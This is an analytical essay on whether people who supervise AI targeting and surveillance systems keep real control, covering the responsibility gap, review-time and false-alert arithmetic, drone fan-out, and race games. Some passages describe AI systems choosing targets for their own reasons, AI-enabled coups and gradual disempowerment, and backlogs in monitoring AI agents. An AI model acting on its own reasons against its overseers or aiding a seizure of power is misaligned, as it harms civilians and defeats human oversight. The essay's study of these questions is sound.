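# Human supervision of AI surveillance and targeting: formal accountability and effective control

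## Philosophical and legal arguments about responsibility without control

Armies and police forces increasingly use AI to propose military targets and pick out suspects, while people approve or monitor what the software does instead of doing the work themselves. A person whom law or policy names as answerable for a decision has *formal accountability* for it. She has *effective control* only if she also has enough time, independent information, understanding and authority to change the outcome. Critics of these arrangements argue that the people who supervise such systems keep the accountability but lose the control.

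*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is an early statement of this problem from industrial engineering. It looked at process plants, with some examples from flight decks, where a computer ran normal operation and a person stood by to handle the rest. Bainbridge observed that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Those tend to be the hard ones. The operator also has to monitor the system and take over after something has gone wrong.

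Taking over manual control requires skills that decay without use. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a novice makes it oscillate around the target. Someone who has spent years monitoring is a novice again, and has to take over when the process is behaving abnormally. Diagnosis also suffers, because people build knowledge by acting and seeing the results, and retrieve it well only if they use it often. Bainbridge reported a worry that the supervisors of her day, who were former manual operators, relied on skills that later generations would never acquire. Manual operators might also arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a supervisor who has to respond to an alarm at once has no time to do this.

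According to Bainbridge, vigilance studies going back to 1950 had shown that even highly motivated people cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Engineers therefore add an alarm, but someone still has to notice when the alarm fails. Some managers made operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Her most general point is that the supervisor has been given "an impossible task". The computer is there because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, so nobody can verify in real time that it is following its rules. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if human judgement was too poor for the job to begin with, it is unclear what standard to use.

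Bainbridge's paper is a short analysis with no experiment of its own, and not all of it applies to war. The vigilance finding fits a person *on the loop*, who watches a machine act and can interrupt it. It does not fit an officer *in the loop*, who must approve each nomination (each proposed target) before anything happens and so has enough to do to stay alert. The loss of skill does apply to her, but the checking problem applies only in part, because Bainbridge had in mind decisions that a programmer can fully specify. Whether a strike would do disproportionate harm to civilians is not such a decision, so a human reviewer has something to add, provided she has information on which to base a judgment.

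Bainbridge thought that designers could address these problems by giving operators manual control for part of each shift, or good simulators, and by making the computer work by methods and at a rate that a person can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. A buyer who wants real supervision must therefore give up some of the speed that the machine was bought to provide. She saw no role for a human in failures that unfold within seconds. If the automatic response to such failures is not reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought that nobody should build the plant.

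### The responsibility gap

Bainbridge asked whether supervisors can do their job, and philosophers later asked whether it is right to blame them when they fail. Matthias gave an argument on this second question in *The responsibility gap* (2004).

1. We may justly hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it: she knew the relevant facts, could freely form a decision, and had alternatives to choose from.
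2. With an ordinary machine somebody meets this condition. The manual sets out what the machine will do, and an operator who puts it to use accepts responsibility for that. If it does something else, the manufacturer answers.
3. A machine that keeps learning in use changes the rules by which it acts, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a given case.
4. For some machine actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to bear responsibility justly.

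Matthias added that society will not give such machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the work.

One of his examples was a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images in places without a senior pathologist. An expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but he dismissed this remedy in a footnote because if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. He also said supervision is impossible when the machine has information that the operator lacks, or when it works too fast and with too many variables for a human to control it in real time. Neither circumstance requires the machine to learn, though learning is supposed to be the source of the gap. A program that never changes still has information the reviewing officer lacks if it ranks people by data she never sees.

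The third step is weak. People may be able to predict how a machine will behave over a thousand cases even if they cannot predict what it will do in any one of them. Matthias anticipated this objection and replied that a statistic showing that lifts nearly always perform well does not guarantee that a particular lift will not make an error, and so does not help to settle who is responsible if it does. This reply is too hasty, as the case of the military commander will show.

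Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the argument to war and reached a stricter conclusion. He imagined an aircraft directed by an advanced artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. The machine does this for its own reasons, perhaps that prisoners are expensive to guard, and not because of a malfunction. Sparrow held that a war can be just only if someone can bear responsibility for the deaths in it, since otherwise we treat enemies "like vermin". He argued that blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The programmers may have warned buyers that the machine could attack the wrong people, and a machine that learns and chooses will do things they neither foresaw nor encouraged. The commanding officer took a risk, as an artillery officer does when shells may land wide, but if the machine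 truly chooses its own targets, he did not control the choice. Sparrow thought the machine could not be held responsible either, because punishment requires a being that can suffer in a way that moves us, and no foreseeable weapon can. He compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are not fit to bear the blame themselves. Blaming the officer anyway would give the dead someone to hold to account, but it would be unjust to the officer. Sparrow concluded that deploying such weapons is unethical.

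Sparrow's argument depends on the machine having a great deal of autonomy. The motives he allowed it included revenge for destroyed comrades. Decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets and leave the formal decision to a person, have nothing like that autonomy. Sparrow agreed that requiring human approval would avoid his dilemma in the short to medium term, but he doubted that the requirement would last, because the tempo of combat keeps rising, an enemy can jam the link between weapon and overseer, and once one state fields weapons that operate without approval, others have a strong incentive to follow.

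A less famous passage in the same paper is more relevant here. Sparrow described research on fighter cockpits in which software interprets the radar data and shows the pilot moving icons marked as friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision on whether to fire, but he relies on the icons. Sparrow asked whether we can still hold him responsible if an icon is wrong. This version of the problem can arise even when the machine has no reasons of its own, as long as a person bases a decision on information he cannot check.

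### Blame and the nearest human

According to the theory of the responsibility gap, nobody can justly be held responsible, but in practice people usually hold somebody responsible anyway. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that crushes in a collision to protect the driver. She argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system's failure can end up bearing moral and legal responsibility for it despite having had limited control, which protects the technology's reputation.

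Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor because no instrument in the control room directly showed the cooling water level, and the indirect reading they relied on was wrong. The plant's managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began, and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

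Elish goes further by identifying a mechanism in civil aviation. A United States federal regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for, and … the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. This wording stayed the same for decades while autopilots took over most of the flying. For certification, regulators also count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control, whether or not people can do so reliably under those conditions. If the handover then fails, the failure can only be attributed to the pilot. Similarly, if the documentation for targeting software described every output as a recommendation, no strike could count as the software's error, because the software would not formally have made any decision.

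Elish also gave a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press and the courts focused on the manufacturer and its software, and the technicians largely escaped blame. Their screens had shown an error, as if the machine had delivered no dose, and only patients' reports of pain pointed to an overdose. The public also heard of the accidents only after months of inquiry. Elish inferred that crumple zones form mostly in the first days after a highly public accident, around an operator who knew that the system was malfunctioning but lacked the information or authority to fix it.

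Her evidence comes from press coverage and official reports on a few accidents, mostly American, and she said she was studying perceptions of blame, not legal liability. In war, however, it may be more likely that nobody is blamed at all. After an airliner crash there is wreckage, an independent investigator and a public that demands an answer, but often none of these is present when a strike kills the wrong family.

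### Tracking and tracing

Diplomats and campaigners settled on the phrase "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They first explained why having a human in the loop is not enough. That person may be able to influence one part of a process but not the part that matters morally, or may have so little information that the job amounts to pushing a button when a light goes on. She may also be unable to respond properly under the circumstances, or may not understand what the system can do.

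The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action when it comes from a decision mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven built their positive account on this work and count the machine as part of the mechanism, which results in two necessary conditions.

The *tracking* condition requires the whole decision-making system, including both people and software, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts in its surroundings. The test is whether the system would have behaved differently if the facts had been different in a way that matters. One example of failure is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly. Researchers found that it was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would classify a husky in snow as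 a wolf.

*Tracing* requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. This requirement is modelled on the case of a drunk driver, who could not control the car when it crashed but is responsible because he earlier chose to drink, knowing that he would drive.

Suppose an officer who approves a decision-support system's nominations has four minutes for each. Her screen shows a name, an address, a score, and a summary of the phone data behind the score. The man at the address may be a fighter, or he may be the fighter's cousin, who took over the phone last week. If the phone data are the same in both cases, the score will be too. If the screen shows only what the software used, she will see the same screen and make the same decision, however conscientious she is. The arrangement therefore does not track whether the man is a fighter, which is the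 fact that matters most. More time with that screen would not help her. She needs a source that differs between the two cases, such as recent footage of the house or an analyst who has listened to the calls, and enough time to consult it.

The same applies to moral reasons. Suppose a family of six also lives at the address. The system of software and officer responds to that reason if she can learn about the family within her four minutes and reject or postpone the strike because of them, and if her decision stands. It does not if the household never appears on the screen, or if the next shift approves the strike she rejected.

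Four minutes may be ample time to confirm that a radar station is hostile if its signal distinguishes it from stations that are not. Tracking also need not depend on the officer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that the relevant reasons may be those of designers or legislators, so a weapon confined to targets that its sensors reliably tell apart could satisfy the condition without an approving officer. The officer's signature is neither necessary nor sufficient to satisfy it, which is a problem for the view that the signature is the safeguard.

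Tracing depends on what happened before the officer sat down. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. He has a duty to check beforehand whether his equipment will let him do what he ought to do, or to have others check for him. If he could have checked and did not, his responsibility for a later collision traces back to that omission. If he was not at fault, responsibility may trace to the people who designed or maintained the equipment. Designers must also make the check possible. The officer is in a similar position. If she could have asked for the system's error rate, or tested it on cases with known answers, and did not, some of the responsibility is hers. If her unit refused her the figures, it passes to the commander who set the four-minute limit, or to the developers who built a screen without the underlying material.

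Tracing can therefore succeed even when tracking fails. An investigator could name the people who knowingly set up an office in which no one could catch the errors. The theory requires both conditions for meaningful human control, so the office still lacks it, but there is no gap in responsibility. The theory is less helpful in deciding how much control is enough. It refers to a reasonable threshold of reliability for a particular purpose but gives no figure. It also allows for disagreement about which moral reasons are relevant. Two governments could therefore apply both conditions to the same office and reach opposite conclusions.

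### Replies to the gap

The most natural reply is that responsibility lies with the person who decides to use the system. A commander who knows that one nomination in twenty is wrong, and lets a thousand go forward, should expect about fifty errors even though he cannot tell which nominations they will be. Matthias passed over this when he set statistics aside. We hold people responsible for risks they knowingly impose on others, even if they could not have identified the victims in advance. Sparrow's objection that the commander does not control what a truly autonomous machine chooses has little force against software whose error rate staff can measure and whose threshold they can adjust.

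In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens proposed "blank check" responsibility, in which someone of sufficiently high standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the machines do. This meets Sparrow's demand that somebody accept responsibility for each death, and consent removes much of the unfairness to the officer. But it would create formal accountability without improving the chance of stopping a bad strike, unless the prospect of answering for the results led the signatory to demand a safer system before signing. That might happen, depending on whether signatories are ever held to account.

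It is harder to hold the commander responsible under criminal law than the moral argument suggests. Command or superior responsibility applies to superiors who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, and a program is not a subordinate, so prosecutors would have to charge the commander with the attack itself. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, notes that war crimes in the conduct of hostilities have required direct intent, which a commander who merely tolerated a known error rate may lack. She expects the law to move towards knowledge and risk as the mental element, and towards liability for omissions, because the human role in such systems is increasingly oversight and the typical fault will be failing to oversee. When she wrote, nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another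 AI-enabled targeting system.

Others would distribute responsibility among several people. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* argues against Sparrow that the military chain of command already offers a way to determine who is responsible for what autonomous weapons do. One can even argue that too many people are responsible for harms from AI, where the gap theorists saw none. Both arguments seem right about morality, but it is unclear whether institutions can add up each person's share. Bo cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on strikes that involved no AI. In those strikes, the specialist who prepared the target feels that the commander pushed for a low casualty estimate, the commander believes that he acted on good information, and each can tell himself that the fault lay elsewhere. When AI is involved, they can also blame the software.

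Bo argues that the debate is wrong to compare human errors with machine errors, because armies mostly combine humans and machines, and the errors come from the combination. She was answering the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who defends autonomous weapons systems (the AWS of her title). Heller thinks a responsibility gap matters only if it is larger than the one that already exists. A soldier who sincerely mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank commits no crime, so if machines make fewer such mistakes, he finds it odd to object that nobody goes to prison for the rest. Bo replies that people label the training data and decide which behaviour counts as suspicious, such as frequent changes of phone number, and that the software's output then shapes what officers notice and choose. She also points to what another author has called a forced error, in which a person makes the mistake that leads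 directly to the harm, but the earlier state of the system made that mistake inevitable. Classifying such cases as human or machine error helps an investigator very little. She adds that nobody can settle whether machines do better, because armies publish no statistics on human mistakes, and that recognising an object is a smaller task than judging whether an attack on it is lawful.

This does not fully answer Heller's challenge. We lack the figures to judge whether mixed teams of people and software harm fewer civilians, but that lack is not evidence that they harm more. If good figures showed a large reduction in harm, many people would accept some loss of accountability in exchange, and it is hard to call them unreasonable. Bo is more convincing in refusing to treat the existing lack of accountability as a fixed baseline, since governments could change the fact that courts seldom punish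 mistakes in war.

These replies refute the strong form of the gap, in which nobody could justly bear responsibility, at least for decision support. Identifiable people buy the system, set its thresholds and decide how many minutes each case gets, and they can foresee the aggregate results. A weaker claim survives, which is that the person whom law or policy names as answerable for a particular strike may have had no means of changing it, while those who did are further removed and hard to hold liable under present criminal law. Unlike Sparrow's dilemma, this problem has remedies that can be stated in advance. Institutions could give the officer time, independent information and the authority to refuse, or the law could shift the burden up to those who withheld them. The weaker claim can also be tested empirically, and it would be false for officers who supervise targeting software if they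 turned out to catch its errors at a good rate.

### The power to refuse

These arguments all concern mistakes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends, because the humans whose reasons it tracks may have bad reasons. A different argument for keeping people involved applies in that case, and it doesn't depend on accuracy. Rulers who want to watch a population or attack part of it have always needed many other people to do the work, and those people can refuse, go slow or talk to a newspaper. A ruler who needs fewer people is less constrained by their moral objections.

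In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025) argue that states attend to their people's interests partly because they depend on them as taxpayers, workers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over that work, states depend on people less, and people lose influence they had even without voting or protesting. This could happen without anyone intending it. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine deliberate seizures of power. Past plotters needed the support of enough soldiers and civil servants, and this stopped many of them. A small group would not need that support if it had AI systems that could do the same work and were loyal to its leaders. One remedy they propose is for developers to build systems that refuse to help with a coup. This would partly replace the check that human refusal provided, but whoever controlled the systems'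 training would also control what they refused to do.

Historical support for the argument is mixed. In August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup in Moscow collapsed within days. But large staffs have often complied with terrible orders. Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) reconstructs the conduct of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of about 500 mostly middle-aged men whose officers ordered them to shoot the Jews of the Polish town of Józefów in July 1942. The commander offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it, and about a dozen accepted. More dropped out during the day, but Browning estimated that at least four in five of those called on to shoot continued until some 1,500 people were dead. East Germany's Ministry for State Security had around 90,000 full-time employees and well over 100,000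 informants in 1989, and this large workforce enabled its surveillance rather than restraining it. In the same year, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, but the authorities imprisoned him and the army went in under other officers.

These cases suggest that the argument wrongly treats refusal and exposure as the same kind of check. Refusal stops an operation only if a large share of the staff refuse, or a few people who cannot be replaced in time, like the Alpha officers, whereas one person can expose it. Suppose each staff member independently has a one in two hundred chance of taking documents to the press. The chance that at least one does so is about 92 per cent with 500 members and about 5 per cent with ten. The true difference is probably smaller, because the assumption of independence is unrealistic when secret services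 select for loyalty and colleagues frighten one another into silence. Still, staff size matters much more for leaks than for refusal, so automation should weaken the check from leaks first.

Exposure also requires that somebody understand what is happening. In September 2014, 43 reservists of Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, published a letter refusing to take further part in the surveillance of Palestinians in the occupied territories. They objected to the use of private information to apply political pressure and recruit informers, which they could describe because they had worked with the material at length. An officer who sees one nomination at a time, each for a few minutes, may never be in a position to write such a letter. She could decline a case that looked wrong, but she would need to see the pattern across thousands of cases to object to it on moral grounds,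 and that pattern would be visible mainly to those who run the system.

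## Calculations of review capacity and of the pressure to speed up

An officer who has no time to examine a nomination cannot change what happens to it, whatever title the law gives her. How much time she has is a matter of simple division:

time per item = reviewers on duty × hours ÷ items

Suppose a targeting cell, the team that reviews and approves proposed targets, has 20 staff in two 12-hour shifts. Ten are on duty at any moment, so the cell has 240 person-hours a day. If the software nominates 1,000 targets a day, each gets 14.4 person-minutes.

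The example is only illustrative, because its two inputs come from different operations. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the staffing of an American army corps that used the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's targeting software, before 2026. The figure of 1,000 strikes in 24 hours comes from the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. The calculation also leaves out the checks that planners make on many first-day targets well before a campaign begins.

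An article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks gives a much shorter time for the same tempo, about 86 seconds per decision. The two figures are consistent, because 86 seconds is the time one person would have to make each of 1,000 decisions in 24 hours, and ten people working in parallel would each have ten times as long. Which figure applies depends on who has to approve the strikes. A single commander who must sign every strike has 86 seconds for each, however large her staff. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026), which presents a mathematical model of offices where people review AI output, accordingly measures capacity by the attention of the scarcest reviewers rather than by headcount.

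Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow* that proper review is possible only if the number of items, multiplied by the time each one needs, does not exceed the reviewer time available. If a proper check of a nomination takes an hour, the cell can do 240 of its 1,000. It must then approve the other 760 without a proper check or give every case about a quarter of the attention it needs. Naito cites evidence from patent offices on the effects of shorter reviews. When a promotion cuts the hours an examiner gets per application, she searches less and grants more applications, and the patents she grants are on average less valid.

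Hiring more reviewers helps little if the load keeps growing. Naito calculates that if the load grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the staff postpones the overload by 2.6 years. He has not calibrated his model against data, and he meant it for patent offices and courts, where outsiders can submit as much as they like. But a targeting cell's nominations come from the army's own software, and somebody in the army sets the score above which a person is nominated. A commander whose staff cannot keep up can choose to raise that threshold, so the overload persists only if he decides not to raise it enough.

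Daily averages also hide the effect of uneven arrivals. Nominations come in bunches, perhaps after soldiers capture a phone, and some take much longer to check than others. Bartolucci and Vivo use a standard result from queueing theory for the average time a case waits before anyone opens it:

wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average time per case

Here ρ is the share of the reviewers' time that the work fills, and c is the standard deviation of the time per case divided by its mean. If one reviewer's cases average ten minutes, c is 1 and she is busy half the time, a case waits ten minutes on average. At 90 per cent it waits an hour and a half, and at 95 per cent more than three hours. At 100 per cent the queue grows without limit, so a cell whose average case just fits the available time will fall badly behind. Bartolucci and Vivo show that a reviewer who wants to keep the queue down will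 rationally let riskier cases through unchecked and spend less time on those she does check, so scrutiny falls when the office is busiest. A sudden surge is worse. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), on the monitoring of AI agents inside the companies that build them, gives the example of an incident that produces 5,000 flags for a staff able to review about 50 a week. Clearing them would take nearly two years, and the agents may go on acting in the meantime.

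### Errors that remain after review

How much harm a shortage of time does depends on how many errors the reviewers still catch.

remaining errors = items × error rate × (1 − share caught)

If 5 per cent of 1,000 nominations are wrong, there are 50 errors. Reviewers who catch 60 per cent of them leave 20, and reviewers who catch 20 per cent leave 40. (The share caught means little unless the reviewers also pass most of the correct nominations. Someone who rejected 60 per cent of cases at random would catch 60 per cent of the errors too.)

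The cell's own records may suggest the opposite. Naito notes that institutions learn only from the errors they detect. The careful reviewers will have logged 30 bad nominations and the careless ones ten, so a superior reading the logs might think the careless reviewers have the better software. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a missed error comes back to the same team as a complaint or a repair, which gives the employer a reason to care about it. But a strike on the wrong house makes no extra work for the people who approved it unless somebody investigates.

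At ten times the volume, both results rise tenfold, to 200 and 400 remaining errors. This assumes that reviewers catch the same share of errors, which is optimistic if the staff does not grow. The same 20 people would have 86 seconds per case. If their catch rate fell from 60 to 20 per cent as a result, the remaining errors would rise from 20 to 400. To bring them back to 20, the software's error rate would have to fall from 5 to 0.25 per cent. Whether catch rates would fall that far needs to be tested in experiments.

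A defender of the faster system could answer that it also finds ten times as many valid targets, so if reviewers catch the same share of mistakes, the number of mistakes per valid target is unchanged. Naito argues that when errors are grave, the absolute number of failures should decide the matter. The defender's argument has some force if the extra strikes shorten the war or replace cruder ones such as area bombardment, but none if nobody would have considered the extra targets worth striking when finding them took a week.

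### Errors in shared data

Some errors, like the one about the fighter's cousin, are out of reach however long a reviewer looks. Bartolucci and Vivo include them in their model as a floor. The chance that a draft still contains an error after a review of length r is

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) × e^(−κr)

where p₀ is the error rate without review, p∞ is the rate that no amount of review removes, and κ is the reviewer's skill. Suppose that of the 50 wrong nominations, 20 come from a false entry in a database that the software and the reviewer both use, and that every ten minutes of review halves the number of other errors still present. With no review 50 errors remain, and with 14.4 minutes about 31. An hour apiece would leave between 20 and 21. After that more time achieves almost nothing, and a second officer who consults the same database adds nothing either. Her agreement will look like confirmation,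 though she has only read the false entry again.

Consulting a different source does help reviewers catch errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which reviewers checked drafted briefs, some with wrong figures planted in them. It reports that reviewers corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where they looked up a source line that exposed it, and that all 16 missed errors were in reviews where they never looked at such a line. Reviewers who overrated the drafter saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused an expected 135 minutes of trouble later. The experiment was small, and planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Still, the result suggests that a commander should ask what else the reviewers consulted before asking how long they took.

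### False alerts in mass surveillance

Surveillance software often scans everybody, whereas a targeting cell starts from people or places that already look suspicious. When software scans everybody, even a low error rate produces a very large number of false alerts. Suppose a government scans 10 million people, of whom 1,000 are real targets, and its software flags 90 per cent of the real targets and 1 per cent of everyone else. The software produces 900 true alerts and 99,990 false ones, about 100,900 in all, so fewer than one in a hundred is true.

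At five minutes each, the alerts take about 8,400 hours to review, which would take the cell of 20 35 days, working around the clock in shifts. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on American food aid, also uses five minutes per flag. Halving or doubling that time in the simulation changed the cost of the reviews but not which errors staff could correct. In the surveillance example, it would change the total review time to about 4,200 or 16,800 hours.

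If the government finds the staff, and they clear 90 per cent of the innocent people and confirm 90 per cent of the real targets, they will pass on 810 real targets and about 10,000 innocent people, or more than twelve for each target. This optimistically assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the software's. For half of the original alerts to be true, the software would have to flag no more than about one in 11,000 innocent people.

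A narrow search requires much less review, and a larger share of its alerts are true. If investigators first use other evidence to select 100,000 people, among whom are 500 of the 1,000 targets, the same software gives 450 true alerts and 995 false ones. Nearly a third of the alerts are then true, and the review takes 120 hours. However, the search misses the 500 targets outside the selected group. An agency that would not accept this can scan everyone and review only the highest scores, but the software then determines whose case a human ever reads.

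### How many machines one person can supervise

With machines that act alone, the supervisor has to divide her attention among several of them at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a measure called fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate effectively:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long an operator needs to bring it back to that level. If a drone can fly alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one operator can run ten drones.

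This is a ceiling for a perfectly efficient operator. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a drone spends waiting, either because the operator is busy with another one or because she has not noticed that it needs her:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone in the example waits two minutes on average, the maximum number one operator can supervise falls from ten to four. Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits with 12 people, most of them cadets or serving officers, who each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. Under the heavier workload, the predicted capacity fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on how the software supported the operator. Most of the waiting occurred because operators did not notice that a drone needed attention, and these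 waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in a queue.

One group in the experiment was on the loop in the strict sense. The software armed and fired by itself, and the operator had 30 seconds to veto. This removed much of her work, yet the predicted capacity still fell by 36 per cent because she missed problems elsewhere. Another group received advice on how to avoid busy periods later in the mission, and became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. With only three people in each group, these results are suggestive at best, and Cummings and Mitchell offered the formula as an upper limit. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) found that the two most common fan-out models both overestimate how many robots one person can manage. It distinguishes how long a robot can manage alone from how long the person thinks it can. The wider the gap between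 the two, the further the number achieved falls below the upper limit.

A more basic limit is that the formula can count a drone as performing acceptably, and so needing no attention, while it flies smoothly towards the wrong house. If checking the target is part of supervision, interaction time has to include it. With nine minutes of neglect time and a ten-minute check, fan-out is below two even before any waiting is counted. Olsen and Goodrich also noted that a designer can lengthen neglect time by making the robot slower. They thought this a poor solution when the goal is to arrive quickly, but it is one of the simplest options for someone who wants supervision to work. Bainbridge had recommended much the same for process plants.

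### Careful or fast: a model with two sides

Armies could reduce nominations, slow their machines or hire more reviewers. The usual objection is that the enemy will not do the same. To see when this objection holds, suppose that two rivals each choose between careful and fast review without knowing the other's choice. The table gives side A's payoff first and side B's second. The main result depends only on how the payoffs rank.

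| Choices | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| A fast, B careful | 4, 0 | 3, 0 |
| A careful, B fast | 0, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Both fast | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses these prisoner's dilemma payoffs to describe the case for racing to build highly capable AI. If B is careful, A gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If B goes fast, A gets 2 by going fast and 0 by being careful. Going fast is better for A either way, and the same holds for B, so both go fast and each gets 2 when they could have had 3. A promise from B to be careful does not help, because A still does better by going fast even if A believes it completely.

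The stag hunt comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Here each side likes mutual care best. If B is careful, A gets 4 for care and 3 for speed, so A goes fast only out of fear that B will. If B goes fast, A gets 0 for care and 2 for speed. If p is the probability that B is careful, care gives A an expected payoff of 4p and speed gives 3p + 2(1 − p), so A should be careful whenever p is above two thirds. Assurance that the other side will be careful can therefore keep both sides careful. If a careful side got 1 instead of 0 when the other went fast, the threshold would fall to one half.

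*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) makes the last point about states in general. A country that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, while one that a surprise attack could destroy has to act on its fears. Jervis also quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards the Persian border with Afghanistan. It considered what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both did, but, as Jervis points out, it never mentioned the possibility that neither would. Arguments for faster targeting often leave out the same possibility, that neither side speeds up.

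*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, presents autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, and careful review of targets could fit either game. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues for the prisoner's dilemma because rivals value their lead over each other, so whoever pauses alone loses security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such payoffs leave out the harm racing does to the racer, although the harms they have in mind, such as losing control of the technology, are much larger than those of hasty targeting. An army that reviews fast wastes munitions, may kill its own soldiers and may lose allies. Suppose this lowers every payoff for going fast in the prisoner's dilemma by 1.5. Going fast against a careful rival then yields 2.5, less than the 3 for mutual care, and the game becomes a stag hunt. Long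 rivalries can have a similar effect. Jervis notes that when the same two sides play indefinitely, each can gain by staying careful as long as the other does.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs under which, in any single round, both players do better when both are unsafe than when both are safe, a situation game theorists call deadlock. Only the accumulated risk of losing everything makes the race a dilemma, and by the study's formula that happens once the risk passes about 13 per cent. In war, much of the harm from hasty review falls on civilians, who are not players. A government that gives their deaths little weight may be content for both sides to be fast, and no assurance from the enemy would change its mind. Courts, allies or voters would have to penalise the government itself for the mistakes.

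Even in a stag hunt, assurance is hard to get. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot show whether an officer spent fourteen minutes on a file or one. No authority can slow two armies at once, whereas a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone. The model is also crude, and *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that both games are usually inadequate for conflict between states, where the real problem is how to enforce agreements without a higher authority. The model is still useful for showing that anyone who says competition leaves no choice is claiming that the payoffs are those in the first column, and that this claim needs evidence.

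### When speed brings an advantage

Part of that evidence would be about why speed is needed. A missile launcher that drives off ten minutes after firing is a target only for those ten minutes. A bridge will still be there the next day, and a man who sleeps at home every night usually will be too. With an incoming missile, there may be only seconds to respond, which is too short for people to approve each shot, so they have to exercise control beforehand, when they decide what the defence may shoot at.

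Faster review also helps only if review is delaying the strike. If two hours pass between finding a target and hitting it, and review takes 15 minutes of that, cutting review to one minute shortens the total time by about 12 per cent. If an aircraft needs 40 minutes to arrive, staff can review the target while the aircraft is on its way, and the review adds no delay. A force that can deliver 300 strikes a day gains little from approving 1,000. It would do better to use the same staff hours to choose the best 300, with 48 minutes for each.

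The hard cases are those in which the target is about to disappear and the decision is difficult for reasons other than identification. War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical enemy commander in a crowded district, close to a site of great cultural significance. He is a lawful target and his identity is certain, but he is also in contact with a faction that is exploring a ceasefire. He is preparing to leave for an unknown destination. Acting quickly has value because the chance may not return, but so does waiting, because a strike would almost certainly end the talks. Faster software can bring the relevant facts to the decision-maker sooner, but it can't determine how much the ceasefire is worth, and she may need most of the available minutes to judge that.

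### AI as a second reviewer

The shortage of review time may have a technical remedy. War on the Rocks proposes that armies use AI to challenge every one of their own targeting recommendations on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. Some evidence from civilian work suggests that machine help can make review both faster and better. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that pointed reviewers to passages in debt cases. Accuracy rose by 6 per cent, and the time per legal requirement fell by more than a quarter. A saving of a quarter lets the same staff do a third more work, which is worthwhile but would cover only a small part of a tenfold rise in volume.

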